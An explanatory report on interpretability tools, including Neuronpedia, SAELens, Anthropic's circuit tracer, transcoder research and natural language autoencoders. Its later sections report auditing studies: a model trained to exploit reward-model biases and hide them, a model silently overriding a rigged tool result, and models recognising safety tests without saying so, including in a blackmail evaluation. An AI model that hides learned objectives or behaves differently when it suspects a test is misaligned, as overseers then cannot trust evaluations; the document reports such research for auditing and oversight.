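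By the autumn of 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed 40 models and over five terabytes of data. The SAEs and other tools came from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba, and from individual researchers. Gemma Scope 2 alone added more than 64 million features, as Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. That exceeds the rounded total for the whole site in March 2025. The pages and labels appeared later than the weights, which Google released in December 2025. Pages for some of the models were still being uploaded in late January.

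On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, 8.6 million neurons for 9 models, 1.3 million community explanations and a tool called ICA Lens. The site covered neurons before it turned to SAEs. Neurons are often polysemantic, but they are already part of the model, so finding them requires no extra training.

*ICA Lens* also avoids training a large dictionary. It uses independent component analysis, a statistical method for finding directions whose values don't follow a bell curve. The values over many tokens roughly follow that curve along a randomly chosen direction in activation space, but along a direction that responds to one topic, they are near zero most of the time and occasionally very large. ICA Lens looks for these topic-like directions, which a researcher can then inspect and test.

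### SAELens and interp-engine

Decode Research, the small organisation behind Neuronpedia, also maintains SAELens, an open-source library for training and using SAEs. Research groups save their SAEs in different ways, and may name the matrices differently, swap rows and columns, or rescale the activations before training. Someone who misses the rescaling may get features that fire on the wrong text, with no error message.

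SAELens keeps a shared registry of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to the entry format shown on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, each entry records where the SAE's weights are, which model and layer it belongs to, how many features are active on average, and where its Neuronpedia pages are. If the SAE uses another format, the entry also names a function that converts it. A researcher can then replace Google's SAE with a student's in an experiment by changing little more than the name.

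The library can also train several kinds of SAE, including the JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs that Google DeepMind used. Another option, matching pursuit, picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next.

In April 2026, David Chanin, who leads SAELens's development, added a test called SynthSAEBench. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. SynthSAEBench creates artificial activations from about 16,000 known features, so researchers can check the features an SAE finds against the known ones. Chanin used it to compare five SAE designs. The results apply to real models only as far as the artificial activations resemble real ones, which is hard to establish without knowing the real features.

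Lin released interp-engine on 31 August 2026. It runs the models behind Neuronpedia's live tests, steering and other tools. To read or change an activation, a program must specify a place in the model, called a hook point. Hook points and their names differ between models, so code written for GPT-2 may not work on Gemma. interp-engine offers 34 standard hook points that work across model designs (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). It builds on vLLM, a program for running language models quickly that by itself gives access only to the residual stream.

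Lin measured the performance himself. He reports that interp-engine has over 40 times the throughput of Transformers, the standard library from the company Hugging Face, on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a demonstration on the same model, interp-engine finished about seven times faster. The difference may arise because throughput can count many requests running at once, which vLLM handles well. A researcher working on one prompt at a time would probably see a speedup closer to seven times.

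Lin also compared the engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the other tools. He published the comparison scripts, so people with suitable hardware can repeat the checks. Lin says the extra speed lets Neuronpedia host larger models and allow each user more requests.

### The cost of running the site

In early 2024, Lin requested $250,000 through Manifund to run Neuronpedia for a year (*Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*). The budget included $90,000 for taxes. Each month, $3,000 to $5,000 would go to servers and databases, $3,000 to contractors and other help, and $5,000 to $7,000 to Lin's living costs. Servers and databases made up less than a quarter of the total, and most of the rest would pay for one person to work on the site full time. Lin was working more than 70 hours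 a week and doing everything from programming to fundraising. His earlier grants had run out by 9 February, and he was paying the bills himself.

The site's first funding was a $2,500 grant in July 2023, according to *Regranting in 2026*. The donor estimated that the work Lin had already done would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. After the 2024 request, the charitable Long-Term Future Fund paid for a year. The home page now also lists Open Philanthropy, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic as supporters, without amounts, and Lin's 2025 acknowledgements add the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Anthropic has a direct interest in the site because it hosts the public interface for Anthropic's circuit tracer.

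Charitable money also helped make Google's first Gemma Scope suite easier to use. In Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Lin sought a grant to produce 40 million feature pages with automated labels. Even at a tenth of a cent each, that many labels would cost $40,000. Lin wrote that none of the project's other funding was set aside for this. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. Google paid to train the SAEs, but a small outside group and its donors bore at least some of the cost of explaining them to users.

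Decode Research has no published headcount, but the grant documents name only two or three people at a time. The application for the Gemma Scope pages names Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lists Tigges as science lead, and he later left. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Nanda regrets losing the main person with a research background and welcomes Chanin's interest in joining. Manifund lists the donation as $6,800. Chanin is the only donor listed on *Decode*, the organisation's public donation page.

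Reading a stored page takes little computing power, but live requests need shared graphics processors (GPUs). Neuronpedia therefore limits each user to 120 requests an hour for natural-language explanations of activations, which are produced by models Anthropic trained. Each request covers up to 16 tokens, so a user can have at most 1,920 tokens explained an hour, though researchers can ask for more. The site also limits the rate of requests for individual features and directs people who want a lot of data to its bulk downloads. It stores the results of searches and steering so that reopening a shared link doesn't use the GPUs again.

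If Decode Research closed, the SAE weights that their makers keep on Hugging Face would still be available. The fitted versions of Anthropic's Jacobian lens in Hugging Face's *Jacobian Lens*, which carry an MIT licence, would be too. The code would also survive in copies that users have made. By April 2026, there were 98 copies of Neuronpedia's repository on GitHub, and Decode Research's page there shows 196 copies of SAELens.

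The feature pages are more vulnerable. Their text examples and labels are free to download and would fit on a single large hard drive, but the public copy is in storage that Neuronpedia controls, so someone would have to download it before that storage shut down. Links to individual features in papers and posts would stop working unless a new host took over the web address.

If the present host stopped paying for the servers, live testing and steering would be unavailable until someone else paid. A private copy of the site starts with an empty database and no model attached, and the standard setup for a personal computer runs only one model server at a time. That may be enough for a laboratory studying its own SAEs, but a replacement for the public site would need a server for each model and someone to maintain them. Outside researchers already have to email Lin to add new feature pages to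 the shared collection.

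## Anthropic's circuit tracer on open-weight models

Anthropic's circuit tracer draws an attribution graph showing how the features active on a prompt work together to produce the next token. Neuronpedia's feature pages don't show this because they cover one feature at a time. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens, and each arrow has a number for the direct effect of one node on another. Anthropic developed the method on a small research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, both closed. On 29 May 2025 it released circuit-tracer, a free library that applies the method to open-weight models.

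### From a model to a graph

The method first replaces every MLP in the model with transcoders. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) predicts the output of a single MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, preferred cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ.

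Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the strengths of the features that read from it, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP.

CLTs make graphs shorter because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph had them all in layer 1. On a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph can also mislead. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. If the model works that way, the CLT graph doesn't show it.

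Transcoders alone imitate a model poorly. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for the research model, which has 18 layers, had 10 million features. With the CLT in place of the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy predictions. The method therefore makes three adjustments for each prompt it studies:

- It adds back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoders' prediction, as a fixed error.
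- It freezes the attention patterns, the numbers that set how much each token draws on each earlier token.
- It freezes normalisation, a step in which the model divides activations by a measure of their size.

The adjusted model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The direct effects between features are also linear now, so doubling a feature's strength doubles what it adds to the next feature's input. The effect of a source feature s on a later target feature t is

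A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t,

where the sum runs from the layer of s to the layer just before t. In this formula, a_s is the strength of s, d_s,ℓ is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that t reads. The matrix J_ℓ describes how the frozen attention and the residual stream carry a change from the token of s at layer ℓ to the token of t.

Suppose both features are on the same token and nothing alters the signal between them, so J_ℓ drops out. The source has a strength of 5 and writes (0.6, 0.8) at layer 3 and (0, 0.5) at layer 4. The target, in layer 5, reads (1, 1). The dot products are 1.4 and 0.5, so the arrow has a weight of 5 × 1.9 = 9.5. If the target's only other arrows are 1.5 from an input token and −2 from an error, its raw value is 9, and it fires if that exceeds its threshold. The arrows into a feature always add up to its raw value.

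For each target, the program runs one backward pass from the target through the frozen model, using the same procedure that computes gradients in training. This pass gives the direct effects of all earlier nodes on that target at once, so the program doesn't have to calculate J_ℓ in full, which would be wasteful.

The fixed errors appear in the graph as error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in, so a path traced back to one ends there. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

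Freezing attention causes a different gap, because the graph shows what attention moved but not why attention went there. After a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, a model that reads "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" will predict "Sally". It attends to "Sally" because that word came after an earlier "Aunt", but the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained only arrows from "Sally" in the prompt to "Sally" in the output.

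The graph also leaves out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To find out why the model answered a question it should have declined, a researcher has to guess which inactive features to add to the graph.

### Pruning and the replacement score

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The program decides what to keep by measuring how much each node influences the output over all paths. It takes the absolute values of the arrows into each node and rescales them to add up to 1. If N is the table of these rescaled arrows, the total influence of every node on every other is

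B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I.

Here I is the identity matrix, N covers one-step paths, N² covers two-step paths, and so on. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the arrows that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and arrows by a factor of 500. For one prompt, the default settings left 55 nodes, while a looser threshold of 95% left 236, which is a lot for a person to read.

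The same table gives the replacement score, a measure of how much of the computation the transcoders capture. All influence on the output starts either at an input token or at an error node, and the score is the share that starts at tokens:

replacement score = token influence / (token influence + error influence).

Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from one feature and 30% from an error node. The feature gets 60% of its own input from a token and 40% from another error node. The token's influence is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the errors' influence is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the replacement score is 0.42.

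The replacement score falls as paths get longer. If errors contribute a fifth of the influence at every step, tokens account for 64% of it after two steps and 41% after four. CLT graphs have shorter paths, which probably explains much of their advantage. In a representative pair of graphs for the research model, the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the PLT graph 0.37. On a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for each node's inputs, the two graphs scored nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

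A graph can have a high replacement score and still misdescribe how the model works, because transcoders learn to reproduce the MLPs' outputs and could do so by a different mechanism. Researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

### The Dallas example

Given the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma 2 2B predicts "Austin". In the attribution graph for this prompt, the token "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and the token "capital" activates features that promote capital cities. Both sets of features promote "Austin". This suggests that the model first works out the state and then the state's capital.

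Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, tested this on Neuronpedia by steering groups of features:

| Change | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Texas" | Albany |
| Suppress "capital" | Texas |
| Add "California" | Sacramento |

Albany is the most informative answer, because the model would have been unlikely to name another state's capital if suppressing the Texas features had merely damaged it. It still seems to be selecting a capital, but without the information about which state. Without the "capital" features, it gets as far as the state but not the state's capital. Lin calls the results strong evidence for the hypothesis, though not proof.

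Hanna and colleagues measured a similar change with a CLT of 2.5 million features. They took the California features from a second graph, for a prompt about Oakland. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. Sacramento became the most likely next token, with a probability of 30%, and Austin fell from 44% to 9%.

Setting the Texas features to zero would remove them, but Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well below zero before the output changed. They suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism, even when the graph describes their role correctly. In the Dallas graph, some arrows also run straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model takes a shortcut as well as the route through Texas.

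In any such test, suppressing a feature must weaken the features it points to as long as attention stays frozen, because the arrows come directly from the weights. The real test is whether the graph also predicts effects further along. Ameisen and colleagues checked this on 20 prompts by switching off every feature in turn. The effect on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. They also made the same change in the original model and in the adjusted one. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A claim about two neighbouring steps in a graph is therefore safer than one about a chain through the whole model.

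### How the tool was made

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library during the Anthropic Fellows program, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic as mentors. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, where people can make a graph without writing code. The first Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Hanna and colleagues also kept the browser interface from Anthropic's papers.

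Before circuit-tracer, a researcher needed several libraries to find, display and test a circuit, and the libraries didn't always work together. The largest model in earlier open-source work had 2 billion parameters. circuit-tracer handles models with up to 14 billion, partly because it saves memory by keeping the transcoders' decoders on disk and loading them when needed. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself. With this approach, Gemma 2 2B fits on a GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory, which Google's Colab service offers for free. Larger models need up to 40 gigabytes, and Hanna and colleagues planned to support remote execution.

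Prompt length is a tighter limit. Each extra token adds more active features, and the table of direct effects has an entry for every pair of nodes, so doubling the prompt roughly quadruples the table's size. When Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3-4B in August 2025, it accepted prompts of up to 64 tokens. Qwen3-4B can write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and a 64-token graph covers only a small part of one.

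Neuronpedia also had to improve its labels. Many features in these graphs matter for the token they make the model output next, but the site's older labelling method focused on the text that activates them. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025), Lin describes a feature that the older method labelled "citation numbers". The token after its strongest activation was always "8", and a new method based on the following tokens labelled it "say 8". The new labels are short so that they fit in a graph. Lin expects them to miss subtle patterns in longer texts, although he had not yet found a case.

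Users had made almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by 13 June 2025, two weeks after the release. The total had passed 7,000 by August, so most of the graphs were made in those first two weeks. The count doesn't separate graphs made for research from those made by people just trying the Dallas prompt.

None of the models that circuit-tracer first supported belongs to Anthropic, so the release can't have been meant to promote Anthropic's own open models. Anthropic said it hoped others would extend the tools and use them to study model behaviour, which fits the hypothesis that developers want outsiders to test and improve their tools. Other groups began to do both within three months.

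### The joint study of August 2025

In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report on work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode Research, EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire. Four teams divided up eleven transcoder designs, which would have been a lot of work for any one of them. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) take a lot of compute to train because their size grows with the square of the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a fast data-centre GPU. One with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours.

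The main comparison used GPT-2 Small. The teams trained each design on 100 million tokens and calculated replacement scores on 260 prompts. They gave the designs roughly equal numbers of parameters, or about 131,000 features per layer for per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and 33,000 for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The CLTs generally scored higher despite having fewer features. At the sparsity that suits circuit analysis, a few hundred active features per token or fewer, the PLTs were not dramatically worse. The ranking was the same on Llama 3.2 1B. A group that lacks the resources to train a CLT can therefore still do useful work with PLTs.

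Several attempts to get the benefits of CLTs with less compute failed or gave mixed results. Skip connections, the extra linear path that many of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders have, lowered the reconstruction error of PLTs, but on GPT-2 this didn't improve replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues believe the extra path passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections helped somewhat, though PLTs with them still fell short of CLTs.

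The teams also tried incremental CLTs, in which features share the weights that write to a given layer. These performed about as well as PLTs of the same size. With a skip connection added, they matched CLTs, but the teams had no firm explanation for the improvement.

Training transcoders to match the model's output also failed to make its computation easier to trace. The teams took PLTs with skip connections and trained them further so that GPT-2, with all its MLPs replaced, would predict the same next tokens as before. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Researchers who want good graphs therefore can't rely on output accuracy as a guide.

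Training sparser transcoders or pruning more makes a graph smaller, and combining the two gave the best results. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. They also found that the order of the training data mattered little, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had reported that leaving activations unshuffled made performance significantly worse. The disagreement affects who can train these tools, because shuffling a billion tokens' worth of activations from Llama 3.2 1B requires storing more than 130 terabytes.

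The graphs for small open models mostly confirmed earlier findings, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the behaviours as often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has features that track where a clause ends, which it uses to parse "the file" in "Because the suspect changed the file" as either the object of "changed" or the subject of what follows. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found features that promote larger numbers only when the first year ends in a number close to 11, and another feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

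Narrow features like these may partly be a product of the tool. Earlier research found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. Attribution graphs of addition instead show features that work like entries in a table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Transcoder training rewards accurate outputs from few features, and nothing in it preserves the shape of the model's representations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into pieces. The pieces still work, and Ameisen and colleagues see them as high- and low-precision versions of the same method, but the helix is not apparent from the pieces.

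Each graph also covers only one prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but researchers have to compare many graphs to find the general rule for adding any two numbers, and they still did most of that by hand. Lindsey and colleagues add that in many cases the graphs had too many error nodes for them to trace the important part of a circuit.

### What other groups added

EleutherAI wrote Attribute, a separate program for attribution graphs that supports cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). When circuit-tracer came out, it supported only per-layer transcoders (PLTs), and it added CLTs later. Having a second implementation also lets researchers check whether a surprising graph comes from the model or from a bug in one of the programs.

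EleutherAI's other contribution, clt-training, is for groups with few GPUs. It computes activations as it needs them instead of storing them, so it doesn't shuffle them. It also splits a CLT's output weights between GPUs so that the GPUs exchange only the few active features. In a test on four GPUs, this method used 48% of their theoretical computing power, compared with 40% when the library split the weights by feature.

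In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta used circuit-tracer to look for reasoning errors. They trained PLTs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the model solve problems step by step. For each step, they made an attribution graph and reduced it to statistics such as the number of active features, their average influence and how densely the arrows connect them. They then trained a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using only these statistics.

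They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems in words) | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The other methods used the model's output probabilities or its raw activations. The graphs evidently contain information about errors that those methods miss, although less of it comes from the connections between nodes than the paper's title might suggest. On arithmetic, removing the statistics about those connections lowered the score only to 90.9, while removing the statistics about the features' strength and influence lowered it to 88.3.

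The classifier would be hard to use as an alarm. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, and at a setting that catches 95% of errors, the classifier also flags 79% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would find 19 of the 20 errors and raise about 7,900 false alarms. It also transfers poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic alone, it scored 57.0 on GSM8K, below the best simple method. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance. Zhao and colleagues say the approach takes too much computation to be a practical checker.

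It was more useful for diagnosis. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The classifier flagged that step, and the graph for that step contained an unusually strong feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set the feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. The researchers fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two repairs show that features found this way can cause errors, but they don't show how often such repairs would work.

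Zhao and colleagues published their transcoders, which use the TopK rule. Lin and colleagues reported in April 2026 that circuit-tracer couldn't load TopK transcoders until Hanna and Zhao added support for them. Anyone can now make graphs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Meta's transcoders and the library that Anthropic's fellows wrote.

Others have used the library to study reasoning models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains transcoders on what changes when a base model becomes a reasoning model, then traces why the reasoning model writes "Wait" before it reconsiders an answer. The largest contributions came from features that directly promote such words. The graphs looked similar when the model seemed confused by a typo in the prompt. These results identify the last step before the word, but they don't explain what made the model reconsider.

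OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University, worked on the gap left by frozen attention. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which determines which earlier tokens to draw on and what to copy from them. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces the layer with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Lorsa has many more heads than the original layer, but only a few are active for any token, and each writes along a single direction. A Lorsa head can therefore appear in a graph much as a transcoder feature does.

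OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Since April 2026, people have been able to use these to make attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, including one for the Dallas prompt. Selecting a Lorsa node shows why it attends from one token to another. Attention depends on a match between the two tokens, so the explanation usually involves a pair of features, one on each token. In the Aunt Sally example, the pair would be a feature for "Aunt" on the last token and a feature on "Sally" indicating that the previous word was "Aunt".

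With about a hundred active features on each token, every two tokens have some 10,000 feature pairs. Ameisen and colleagues had identified this rapid growth in pairs as an obstacle to explaining attention. Neuronpedia lists only the pairs that contribute most.

When Lorsa is trained, a substantial share of its parameters end up doing nothing. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) traces this partly to the random starting weights. The outputs of an attention layer occupy only some of the available directions, and heads that start out pointing elsewhere may never become useful. When all the heads started within the directions that the original layer uses, far fewer parameters ended up unused and the reconstruction was more accurate.

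## Anthropic's natural language autoencoders and Jacobian lens

Reading an attribution graph takes time because someone has to label the features and piece them together. In 2026 Anthropic released two tools that turn an activation directly into words. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), released in May, writes a few short paragraphs about an activation. The Jacobian lens, released in July, gives a ranked list of single tokens. Both tools describe what an activation contains, but a researcher still needs something like an attribution graph to find out how the model computed it.

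### How a natural language autoencoder learns

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the language model they want to study. The activation verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Like an SAE, an NLA forces the activation through a bottleneck, but the bottleneck is ordinary text instead of a list of feature strengths.

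The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector and a placeholder token. The activation replaces the placeholder's usual embedding. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one under study, followed by a linear map. Each NLA therefore works with activations from a single layer.

A verbalizer that has never had an activation in its input writes nonsense when given one, so training starts with example summaries for it to imitate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what information a language model would be representing at each cut. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations at the same points, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this initial training, an NLA typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

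Reinforcement learning then improves the pair. For an activation h, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and each description z earns the reward

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). One description leads the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.6), which earns −0.08, and another leads it to (1, 0), which earns −0.8. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the better description. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to get closer to (0.6, 0.8) from either text. An extra penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

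### Why a false description can earn a good reward

This reward does not depend on whether a description is true, or even readable. Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could end up using a code that people can't interpret. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the trained NLAs used a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the verbalizer and reconstructor seem to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning. The verbalizer could also get a high reward by copying the input. It sometimes quotes whole sentences, but it can't copy a whole training text because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training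 texts were longer.

A false statement can help the reconstructor even when the text is plain and readable. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the passage didn't mention. The name still indicates Korean history, which is roughly what the activation represents. When the researchers deleted individual claims, removing a true one hurt reconstruction most on average, and removing a false claim related to the topic hurt more than removing an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to use the reconstructor to tell whether a single claim was false.

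Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the input text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, so the reward probably didn't cause them. The warm start may have contributed. Opus could see the whole passage when it wrote its summaries, but a verbalizer trained to imitate them has to guess any detail the activation doesn't contain.

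All these checks concern the input text, which a researcher can read directly. Claims about what the model has inferred or intends are more interesting, but there is nothing to compare them with. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could add conclusions that aren't in the activation. An SAE's features come from a much simpler calculation, which is less able to add information.

### Steering with an edited description

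Researchers can test a claim about the model's internals by changing the NLA's description and checking whether the model's behavior changes with it. Claude Opus 4.6 follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model starts the second line, the NLA's description mentions a rabbit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that description so that the rabbit became a mouse, "habit" became "house" and the carrots became cheese. They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two outputs, and added it to the real activation:

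h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. At strengths of 0.5 and above, no completion ended in "rabbit". The edit worked as intended only about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The test also has a weakness, because the new description contained the word "mouse". The edit might have made that word more likely anywhere, with no plan involved.

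Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a token at the end of the formula and steered Opus with the difference. This produced odd answers much more often than steering in a random direction did. The edit didn't name any number, so the description must have captured something about the reward that affects the answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment apparently can't be repeated through Anthropic's public API.

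### Use in audits

NLAs have been most convincing where they suggested an explanation that researchers could then check by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript where the model replied in Russian, the NLA descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian, starting even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

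In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question.

The auditing game is a harder test, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and Haiku learned to exploit most of them and to hide this. An auditing agent won if it discovered that the model had learned these were documented biases.

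According to Anthropic's announcement, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The improvement is large, but agents with an NLA still failed in at least 85% of runs. The NLA's training text didn't include the Oxford documents, but the NLA had an advantage because both its halves began as copies of the altered model, which had learned from those documents. A real-world auditor with the model's weights would have the same advantage.

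The layer also mattered. Explanations from an NLA just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from an NLA two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. When the agents could search the pretraining data, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them, since it may behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without saying so. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grader found a reference to a test in any of the descriptions.

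| Transcripts | Counted as aware |
|---|---|
| Coding tasks that allow destructive actions | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark | 26% |
| Anthropic's internal Claude Code sessions | 4% |
| Claude.ai conversations | under 1% |

Each transcript has 50 chances to be flagged, so if the method wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would count about 5% of transcripts as aware. The low rate for real conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least in ordinary use. Both flagged Claude Code sessions were about designing evaluations.

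The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own output. As expected, the measure rose on 6 evaluations when the researchers steered the model toward the idea of being tested, and fell when they steered it away. It also fell or stayed the same on 11 evaluations when they made the prompts more realistic, although several of the differences were within the noise.

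In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than Claude had openly expressed. The response was several thousand tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the relevant part. But even the descriptions for tokens next to Claude's open remark didn't mention a test. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how often the model recognises one.

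### What Anthropic released, and what others made with it

Anthropic published its training code and four trained NLA pairs. *NLA Models*, Kit Fraser-Taliente's collection on Hugging Face, lists one each for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. It doesn't include the NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so outside researchers can test the method but can't repeat the case studies that best support it.

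The results for Claude may not carry over to the released pairs either. About 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, while half of the reinforcement learning data for the open ones was chat data. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* gives 75.2% of variance explained for the Qwen pair on data like its training data, but no figure for how often the descriptions are false. When Lin and Chanin announced that Neuronpedia was hosting two of the pairs, they warned users about confabulation and asked for NLA benchmarks that are hard to game.

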